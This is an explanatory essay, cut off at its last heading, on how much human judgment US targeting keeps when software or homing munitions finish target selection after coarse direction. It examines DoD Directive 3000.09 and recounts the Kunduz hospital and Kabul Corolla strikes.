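# How much human judgment remains when AI finishes targeting after coarse human direction

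## How a target is chosen, and where a person can judge it

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and matching each target to a weapon or some other means. In the US armed forces, staff do this through set phases, lists and approvals, and many people handle a target before anyone fires at it. Software now does some of this work. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". How much judgment this requires depends on what remains for a person to judge, which is hard to see without knowing how targets are chosen.

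Most orders to attack are general at first. A commander may order the destruction of an enemy's air-defence radars, or of any armoured vehicle that crosses a certain road before dawn. Such an order is a *coarse direction*. It specifies a class of targets, an area, a time, a priority or a description, but not the particular object that a weapon will hit. Choosing that object is *finishing*, whether a person, a program or a munition does it.

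### One target, from objective to assessment

US doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides targeting into six phases, which may overlap or run out of order. An invented example shows who decides what. The target is a vehicle workshop on the edge of a provincial town, where analysts suspect mechanics repair the trucks that carry and launch ballistic missiles. A clinic stands 150 metres away.

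**Objectives.** The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in the operation, first sets the aims. In this example, the aim is to stop the enemy launching ballistic missiles. The commander also issues guidance on priorities, how to identify targets, and who may validate targets and approve lists on the commander's behalf. The evidence at this stage concerns the enemy's forces as a whole. The guidance is a coarse direction, given by a commander who has probably never heard of the workshop.

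**Target development.** Intelligence analysts work down from the missile force to its components, such as launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links and roads, and then to particular places. They ask how much the missile force depends on each place and how easily an attack could disable it. An analyst with satellite images of launcher-sized trucks in the yard, and perhaps an intercepted call, nominates the workshop and opens an electronic folder on it. This is the finishing decision, and the analyst who makes it probably looks at the raw evidence more closely than anyone later in the chain will.

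**Vetting.** Specialists from other intelligence agencies may then read the folder and judge whether the building does what the analyst thinks it does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have been inconsistent about how much this matters. Their *Target Development Standards* (2016) let a commander forgo vetting but advise against it, warning that operational risk may rise significantly. The 2018 doctrine describes vetting as optional and suited to targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may also have a civilian use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. A workshop that might service buses as well as launchers ought to be vetted, but the commander may skip this step. If the specialists do vet a target and have doubts, those doubts do not restrict the commander's authority to strike.

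**Validation.** An officer with delegated authority, typically the head of operations, decides whether a strike on the workshop would serve the commander's guidance and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A legal adviser makes a recommendation first. Both work from the folder, so if it describes a bus garage as a launcher workshop, a careful lawyer can reach a conclusion that would be correct for a workshop but is wrong for the garage. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, and must be validated again before anyone may engage it.

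Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, each command limits how old the information behind a listed target may be, and a target that exceeds the limit comes off the list. But a target is vetted again only when someone has observed a significant change in what it does. The age limit is therefore the main safeguard against changes nobody has noticed. How well it works depends on the interval the command picks and on whether staff look at the target again or just renew the date.

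**Collateral damage estimate.** Planners choose a weapon, and trained analysts estimate the harm it would do to people and buildings nearby. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since superseded, set out five levels of analysis, from an initial check to a casualty estimate. According to its list of revisions, positively identifying the target is not primarily the estimating analyst's responsibility. The analyst therefore assumes that the folder describes the workshop correctly and estimates the harm to the clinic. The 2018 doctrine rules out a purely numeric decision, and strikes whose expected harm exceeds the limits for the theatre go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

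**No-strike check.** Staff also compare the workshop and its surroundings with the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as schools, hospitals and religious buildings. The regional commander approves the list. Under the 2015 instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the data on schools and cultural sites, and its medical intelligence centre maintained the data on health facilities. The clinic is on the list, so the planners may pick a smaller weapon. If it had opened only last month, it might not be listed, and even a careful check of the list would miss it.

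**Approval.** The services' commands nominate targets, staff merge the nominations into one prioritised draft, and the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends it. By this point targeting staff have condensed each folder into a short brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. The commander can judge whether to assign an aircraft to the workshop ahead of a fuel store, but relies on subordinates to determine whether it is a workshop at all.

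At weapon release, the crew attacking a fixed target planned in advance mostly confirms earlier decisions. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out that the pilot may have had no part in identifying or selecting the target, and that everything the pilot knows about it before release comes from sensors and computers (*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank).

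Crews and controllers have more to decide in *dynamic targeting*, the faster procedure for targets that appear during current operations. Suppose a launcher drives out of the workshop. Staff must find it, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to attack, engage, and assess the result. They must positively identify it, perhaps by its visible shape or electronic emissions, and still validate it as a target against the commander's guidance and the law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence as in deliberate planning but accept that staff may know less about the target when they strike. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, its crew may complete nearly the whole sequence with much less outside coordination.

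**Assessment.** After the strike, analysts estimate the damage to the target, how well the weapon worked and what else it harmed, and recommend whether to strike again. If they check only whether the bomb reached its coordinates, they will report a success even if the target was really a bus garage.

Throughout the targeting process, anyone who plans or decides on an attack has a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object. *When Intelligence Fails*, a 2026 legal analysis from Just Security, explains that this duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which lawyers widely accept as binding custom even on states outside the protocol, such as the United States. What is feasible depends on the time and means available. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in the 2023 wording that the Lieber Institute's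 *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes, permits an attack despite some doubt if commanders decide in good faith on the available information and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

### Three places where software can finish the choice

In the workshop example, the commander's direction was coarse from the start, and people filled in the rest without needing a computer to choose anything. Software can take over that task at three points in the targeting cycle, and each point leaves a different person with something different to review.

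A program can build the target list by comparing imagery, intercepted signals and old records with a description, such as "places that service missile launchers", and returning a set of addresses. An analyst would otherwise do this work. Officers may still vet and validate every entry, but they start with the evidence the program selected, and unless they look for more, they are only reviewing that same evidence.

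Software can also finish the targeting at the recommendation stage, when staff match targets to weapons. Given four hundred validated targets and a dozen aircraft, a program can propose that one aircraft hit the workshop at two in the morning. All four hundred may be lawful targets, but the ranking determines which of them the aircraft attack that night. A program that finds, ranks or recommends targets in this way without releasing a weapon is a *decision-support system*. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes the position of the commander who receives such a recommendation. It arrives at 02:47 with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has never met anyone in the allied intelligence cell that spent sixteen hours on the target's pattern of life. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal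 officer to give advice. The decision is formally wholly human, but it is less clear what the commander could know in that time beyond what is on the screen.

The remaining place where a target can be chosen is inside the munition, after launch. An operator sends a weapon towards an area where launchers may be hiding. Its seeker switches on, searches an area called the *acquisition basket*, and locks on to whatever fits its programmed description. CNAS (2016), in a summary of a brief by Scharre and his colleague Sayler, describes future weapons that would select their own targets over a wide area in this way. If the basket holds only one vehicle, which the operator has already identified, the seeker just steers the weapon to it. But if the basket covers ten kilometres of road with farm lorries on it, the seeker makes the choice that the analyst had to make in the workshop's case, and nobody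 can review that choice before impact unless the weapon sends back pictures and can be recalled.

### How people handle a machine's advice

A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with the machine for good reason. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite other available evidence. Experimenters have measured it in several professions. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, traces it to fast, automatic reasoning, which readily accepts suggestions, suppresses doubt and draws confident conclusions from whatever information is at hand. In his example, an observer sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for a fighter, then looks around and sees a wolf going after the man's goats. *Complacency* is a related failure of attention. An operator who has watched a system perform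 well for months monitors it less closely, especially when busy with other work, and so misses evidence that should have raised a doubt. An operator with automation bias may see that evidence and still follow the machine's advice.

Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, sorts human control of weapons into five levels:

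1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

He considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the person really deliberates, but he warns that people may simply take the top entry in a ranked list. He rejects the other levels. He thinks approval at level 3 encourages automation bias, and a short time to veto at level 4 makes it worse because the attack goes ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it.

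Sharkey's strict conditions for adequate control include full awareness of the target area at the moment of attack and a means of calling the attack off quickly. Horowitz and Scharre had already objected to these demands when Sharkey's committee made them in 2014, arguing that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since the catapult, and that a stone could not be recalled once thrown. They also count at least thirty countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision, without a separate human decision for each shot. This is a persuasive argument against absolute requirements, but it does not address Sharkey's narrower claim that people judge worse when a machine has already proposed the answer and time is short.

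The scale is also weak here because it covers only the last exchange between program and person. An officer who watches the workshop through a separate sensor for an hour before approving a single recommendation sits at level 3. An officer who picks from ten names in a minute sits at level 2, despite knowing less. A commander who deliberates all afternoon would seem to reach level 1, even if a program put the workshop on the list.

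### Five questions for each case

Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. This person has no meaningful control over the weapon because they know nothing about the target or the context. Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers have tested the weapon and trained its operators. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a different test, based on time, geography and discernment. The five-question working test for the cases that follow draws on this literature.

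1. *Did the person have evidence about the particular object?* Article 36, the British group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, asked that operators know why a system had suggested any specific object. Knowing that the list as a whole is usually right is a different kind of knowledge.
2. *Was there time to weigh it?* This comes from Sharkey's condition that a commander have time to deliberate on the nature of the target, the need for the attack and its likely incidental effects.
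3. *Was the evidence independent of the machine's?* An independent check uses evidence other than the evidence that produced the recommendation. The article in The Cove would have legal officers ask whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on verification held apart from the AI.
4. *Could the person refuse?* Sharkey asks for a means to suspend or abort an attack. A working abort switch is part of that, and so is the authority to use it.
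5. *Did refusals change outcomes?* Only the record of what happened can answer this. An officer may take the workshop off tonight's list and find it on tomorrow's, with the same folder behind it.

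## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons and the phrase it adopted

Directive 3000.09 is an internal US Department of Defense policy on developing, testing, buying and using weapons that can do some of their work without a person. It binds the armed services, the regional commands and the department's agencies. It is not a law, and the deputy secretary of defense, who signs it, can waive parts of it. The department first issued it on 21 November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version on 25 January 2023. Both versions contain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

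### Why the text has no "human in the loop"

Paul Scharre, co-author of the CNAS primer on meaningful human control, led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 text. The group faced opposing pressures. That summer the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had urged the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the directive came out. In the week of its release, news was spreading of *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a post for Sharkey's committee, Gubrud (2012) observed that the United States was the first country with an official policy on such weapons, and that the policy presumed it would build and use them.

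"A human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve each engagement before a weapon fires. Neither version of the directive uses the phrase, perhaps because a strict rule of that kind would have needed exceptions for two kinds of weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) allowed crewed ships and bases to defend themselves against sudden or massed attacks with weapons that people supervise without approving each shot. It also classed homing missiles that find their targets after launch as semi-autonomous, although nobody approves anything once they are in the air.

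A requirement for a human "in the loop" would also have been easy to satisfy without much thought. The person in Horowitz and Scharre's example, who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, is in the loop. The word "judgment" at least refers to what that person lacks. This explanation of the wording is an inference from what the directive permits, and the drafters may have had other reasons.

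In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains neither that phrase nor such a rule, and it has a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop.

### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author on the primer, oversaw the 2023 revision as director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He told reporters that one aim was a common understanding of the directive "both inside and outside the Pentagon", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). He also told them that the timing was due to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives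 every ten years, and called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". The department's own news service likewise reported that the core was unchanged (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

That is true of the policy sentence. The definitions and the scope changed more.

| Passage | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sentence | Weapons "shall be designed to allow" appropriate levels of human judgment | Weapons "will be designed to allow" them |
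| Autonomous weapon | After activation, can choose and attack targets with no further action by "a human operator" | The same, with "an operator" |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that "a human operator" has selected | The same, with "an operator" |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
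| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks; a class or type of target does not count |
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe that fits the intentions of commander and operator | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that fit them |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets if its link fails | No such clause |
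| Systems that are not weapon systems | No mention | Outside the directive |

The widely quoted policy sentence governs weapon design. It requires weapons to *allow* judgment, and other paragraphs require the services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise it. Both versions of the directive set a different duty for people who authorise or carry out an attack, who must act with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. A commander who uses a well-designed weapon thoughtlessly may breach that duty, but does not obviously breach the policy sentence.

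The change from "human operator" to "operator" means very little, although it looks alarming. Both glossaries define an operator as a person, so the revisers only removed a redundant word.

The new definition of target selection is harder to interpret. A determination is a decision to attack something, whereas identification can mean only recognising it, as a program does when it matches a truck in a photograph to a description of a missile launcher. Taken literally, the 2023 wording would count more of what software does as selection. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still lists "identifying potential targets" among the functions a weapon may perform on its own if the operator keeps control of the decision to select. The two definitions are consistent only if an object remains a *potential* target until an operator accepts it. Neither specifies what the operator must know about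 the object before accepting it.

Dropping the lost-communications clause matters less than it seems to. Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon had to satisfy the clause to avoid review by senior officials. Under the 2023 text, a weapon meant to work autonomously in any mode cannot avoid review by being classified as semi-autonomous. An attack drone that chooses a new target after jamming cuts its link, a current issue in Ukraine, would therefore need senior review under either version.

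### Selecting a group instead of an object

The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous even when the operator selects only a "specific target group" and the weapon chooses which member of the group to strike.

The 2023 definition adds a limit on how coarse the operator's direction can be. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels as examples of a target group, and excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target". An operator who selects the six tanks now parked behind a certain wood has selected a group, but one who selects "T-72 tanks" has only named a type, and a weapon that then searches for one is autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), the Israeli Harpy drone, which has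 hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably counts as autonomous for this reason.

The definition's requirement of a discrete group is the directive's clearest constraint on coarse direction, but the definition contains no rule for when a group stops being one. Just Security's analysis describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted by aerial reconnaissance twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that the operator selected the ones they find, some of which may never have belonged to the formation.

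### A warship, a freighter and one missile

The directive also counts a homing munition that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in its acquisition basket when the seeker switches on are those the operator selected. The clause is the same in both versions of the directive except for the word "human".

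Suppose a patrol aircraft identifies an enemy warship 20 kilometres from a civilian freighter. A crew 100 kilometres from the warship selects it and fires a missile that flies at 900 kilometres an hour and takes 400 seconds to arrive. A warship doing 30 knots can travel about 6 kilometres in that time, so the missile's seeker must search a circle of that radius around the ship's reported position. The freighter, which is slower, cannot reach the circle before the missile does. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person chose the ship and the seeker only has to find it again.

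Now suppose the aircraft's report was already twenty minutes old at launch. The warship has had 1,600 seconds to move instead of 400. The circle's radius grows to about 25 kilometres and its area increases sixteenfold, so the freighter may well be inside it. The crew can reduce the danger by getting a fresh position, approaching from the side away from the freighter, or switching the seeker on late so that it searches a narrower strip. If they do what they can, the missile still counts as semi-autonomous, even if a real chance of hitting the freighter remains. The clause requires tactics that maximise the probability of engaging only the selected target, but it sets no minimum for that probability. If the missile does hit the freighter, the directive classes the result as an "unintended engagement", and the missile's classification does not change.

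If the crew take no such steps and trust the seeker to tell a warship from a freighter by its radar image, the clause no longer covers the missile. The case for calling it semi-autonomous would then depend on the crew's intention to hit the warship. The clause refers to the only "targets" in the basket, and the glossary does not define a target, so someone could argue that a freighter's presence does not count because a freighter is never a target. But this reading would defeat the purpose of the clause, which makes sense only if "targets" includes anything the seeker might lock on to.

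Finally, suppose no aircraft has seen a warship, and the crew fire the missile at the same patch of sea with instructions to hit any warship there. They have selected a class of target, so the missile is now an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval for that use. The missile and its seeker are unchanged, but the classification depends on what the crew knew and chose before launch. An observer could not work it out from the missile alone.

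A weapon's category can therefore depend on procedure as much as on engineering. Just Security's analysis gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators make the final decision to attack. Under the directive, though, commanders need specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories.

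### Software that recommends targets

The 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The 2012 text excluded unarmed, uncrewed platforms and cyberspace systems but had no such general exclusion. The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which is one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient. Under this definition, whether a decision-support system is part of a weapon system depends on how closely it is tied to a weapon.

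A program that lists suspected missile workshops might run on a headquarters server, where officers approve its entries and aircraft later drop guided bombs on the approved addresses. In that case, the bombs are semi-autonomous weapons and the program is most naturally read as not being a weapon system. If engineers instead connect the program to a missile battery, so that each entry an officer approves goes straight to a launcher, it is much easier to call the whole arrangement one weapon system. That system would still be semi-autonomous because an officer selects each target, and it would become autonomous only if the engineers removed the officer.

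The officer's work may be identical in the first two arrangements, but the software requirements differ a good deal. If the program were part of a weapon system, it would have to undergo realistic testing against an adversary who tries to deceive it. Its data sources would have to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", and its interface would have to help operators make informed decisions. The directive imposes none of these requirements on a separate program on a server, although that program may influence what gets hit more than the bomb's guidance system does.

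Even if the directive covered such software, it would not settle how carefully the officer must review the output. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires the operator to keep control of the decision to select a target, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require evidence from outside the program. An officer who approves an entry after ten seconds has selected the target in the same formal sense as one who has studied it for two hours.

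*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's analysis is more cautious, but also finds it unclear how the present definitions would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. The CSIS proposal would need a limit, because maps, intelligence databases and weather forecasts also shape the choice of target, and a definition that included all of them would be unworkable. A narrower rule could cover any program that names particular objects for attack.

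Software outside the directive is still subject to the law of war and to the AI Ethical Principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The first principle requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI, whether or not a weapon is involved. The department has been slow to put these principles into practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's Responsible AI plan incomplete as of April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts for this work by February, and the council that coordinates the plan did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

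### What "appropriate" leaves open

The United States gave its fullest public explanation of the phrase in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. According to the paper, "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. The paper also distinguishes judgment over the use of force, which covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, from control of the weapon itself. According to Just Security, a US statement to the UN in 2016 had already defended leaving the term open on similar grounds.

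That list covers how, when, where and why to use force, but not which target to strike. A commander who sends a munition to a certain valley before dawn, to destroy launchers that threaten a city, has made all four decisions. If the munition then selects one of two vehicles in the valley, the commander can still claim to have exercised judgment in all four respects. On this reading, the US standard allows software to finish much of the targeting. A state that insisted on meaningful human control over each attack could accept the same four decisions and still object that nobody had looked at the vehicle.

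Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons, and found that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. Critics object in particular that the directive does not define its central phrase. The glossary indeed defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not "appropriate levels" or "human judgment".

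The United States replies that any fixed level of human judgment would be wrong for most weapons. A ship's crew may have less than ninety seconds before a missile that appears 25 kilometres away hits them. If an officer had to study each missile before firing, the crew would have too little time to defend the ship. But a rule loose enough for the ship would let staff bomb a workshop after a glance at a screen, even if they had a week to study it.

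This is a good argument against a single level for all weapons, but it does not explain why the department has published no levels for particular kinds of attack. The Pentagon already grades other decisions this way. For example, it sends strikes with high expected civilian harm up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. For any planned strike on a building, the department could require someone to examine recent evidence that did not come from the program that proposed the strike. This rule would leave the ship's crew free to fire.

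### Senior review and its exemptions

The directive does not define the phrase, so its practical meaning depends on the officials who apply it. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

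At the first review, reviewers verify that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment and that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or get further input from an operator. They also verify that the design and planned use account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, and they need a preliminary legal review and plans for testing. By the second review, tests and training must have demonstrated what reviewers accepted at the first based on the design and plans. A weapon that has already passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

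The 2023 text exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, an exemption that the revisers added in 2023;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

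The defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target objects. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets must go through senior review. But "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said in the 2023 briefing that Breaking Defense reported. He added that it does not cover science and technology work, which comes before formal development.

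Under the first exemption, a service that classifies its weapon as semi-autonomous avoids both reviews, although the policy sentence and the testing rules still apply. The 2023 text requires Pentagon acquisition guidance to make programmes document why a weapon is exempt. A working group advises on doubtful cases, but only when a service or agency asks. The people who most want the weapon are therefore the first to judge whether anyone senior must examine it, using definitions that depend on intentions and tactics.

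In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version dropped that restriction, though a separate paragraph still requires the services to review the legality of every weapon they acquire or modify. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* was drafted to require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of such waivers.

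Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. Just Security's analysis found no report that the United States has fielded an offensive fully autonomous weapon, and no direct Pentagon statement that it has not.

### The directive in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Three months after that deadline, no published update can be found, and the January 2023 version remains the latest public text. The department could have issued a revision without releasing it.

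The memorandum suggests what a revision would emphasise. The update is to ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An officer could meet this definition by watching a weapon and stopping it when it went wrong, without knowing anything about the target beforehand. The memorandum does not use the words "human judgment". The Pentagon may still keep that phrase, and a Senate bill would write it into law for attack planning, again without defining it.

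Companies are also under pressure over the limits they place on their own software. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The presidential memorandum now requires that no company be able to prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. If suppliers cannot impose limits, more depends on the wording of the directive. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not greatly concerned about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. Reliability guards against a missile malfunctioning and hitting the wrong ship, but it helps less when the missile works as designed and the description in its software also fits a freighter.

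The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has not changed the directive either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, but it is not yet operating. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November confirmed its mission and set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. A new unified command also needs authorisation from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation.

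Once running, the command would fall under the 2023 directive like any other combatant command and would have to use weapons within the terms of their approval. But Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", and the Pentagon plans to consult Congress about giving it powers over acquisition. Under the directive, the military departments, the defense agencies and one combatant command, US Special Operations Command, must design weapons to allow for human judgment, train their operators and submit the weapons for senior review. If the new command starts developing its own weapons, the Pentagon will have to add it to that list or leave those duties with the services that supply it.

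## Two strikes in which people did the final matching: Kunduz 2015 and Kabul 2021

People choose wrong targets even when software doesn't help them, and two US strikes in Afghanistan are among the best-documented examples. In each, people received a description, looked for the object that fitted it, and chose one that had nothing to do with the enemy. These cases are a human baseline for judging software that does the same work.

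### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship, which circles its target and fires from one side, attacked a trauma hospital in the northern Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital. The crew was supporting Afghan troops and the US special forces with them, and meant to hit a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres away. Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the investigation, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses, according to CENTCOM (2016), the US command responsible for the region.

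The crew received the target as coordinates and a verbal description of a large building. General John Campbell, then the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, said at a press conference in November 2015 that the aircraft was circling several miles further out than usual, which made its sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field. The crew looked for the closest large building and found the hospital, which roughly fitted the description.

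When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the same coordinates led the sensors to the correct building. The crew now had two candidate buildings, which gave them their best chance to catch the error. They discussed the target with the ground force commander and the controller directing aircraft fire from the ground. They then turned the weapons back to the building they had looked at first, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The ground commander could not see either building, so he could repeat the target's description but could not tell the crew which building they were watching.

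The hospital was on the no-strike list. MSF had given its correct coordinates to several US officials, and staff had entered them properly. The crew had no ready access to the database in flight, but their headquarters at Bagram airfield did. Campbell said that the crew radioed headquarters a minute before firing and gave the hospital's coordinates as the target's. Nobody there realised that they matched an entry on the list. Headquarters could have caught the error by comparing the two sets of coordinates, without seeing the building or making any judgement about the Taliban.

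The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, MSF staff told several US officials that the hospital was under attack. Officers relayed the message through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground understood which building the gunship was hitting. He stopped the attack at about 2:38. Investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. MSF later put the deaths at 42, including 14 of its staff.

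Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM did not call this a war crime because nobody involved had known the building was a hospital, and it said the term is typically reserved for intentional acts. The investigators named sixteen service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Their superiors removed one officer from command, issued reprimands, ordered counselling and retraining, and had boards review the flight certification of three aircrew members. These measures were all administrative, and no one faced a court martial.

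### The white Corolla in Kabul

In August 2021 American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport after the Taliban took the city. On 26 August an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at one of the airport's gates. Three days later a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family's courtyard and killed ten civilians. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to protect civilians in war, lists seven children among the dead, the youngest aged two. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

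After CENTCOM investigated, the Defense Secretary ordered a second review from outside the chain of command, led by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general. His report is classified, and the Pentagon released only a one-page summary, according to The Intercept (2021). The public account of his findings comes mainly from his briefing to reporters on 3 November 2021. The detailed timeline comes from General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of CENTCOM, in the transcript *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (CENTCOM, 2021).

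McKenzie said that in the 36 hours before the strike, commanders at the airport and the strike cell (the team running the drones) received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them conflicting. One of the most frequent reports was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence indicated that the group's planners were using a particular compound, which as many as six Reaper drones were watching. When a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. and its occupants collected a bag, the cell began to follow the car.

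Over the next eight hours Ahmadi picked up passengers, stopped at several buildings and dropped the passengers off. Late in the morning the men unloaded bags and jugs from the boot, at about the time an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies, according to a new report. In the afternoon they loaded items that the US strike cell took for explosives. The car spent more than three and a half hours in total at a compound that housed an office of Nutrition and Education International, Ahmadi's employer. McKenzie used the words "we now know" about the compound, which suggests that the strike cell did not know what it housed at the time.

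At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day. A man walked up to the car, and the cell took him for an accomplice. They believed no civilians were nearby and fired two minutes later, while the car was stationary. The explosion was larger than a Hellfire missile should have caused, so they reported that explosives in the car had gone off. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

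Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). His team reviewed the same data and intelligence as the cell. The video showed evidence of a child at the scene two minutes before the strike, but Said thought analysts could easily have missed it in real time (The Washington Times, 2021). He recommended no discipline, and the Pentagon decided that December not to punish anyone.

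### How eight hours of watching can mislead

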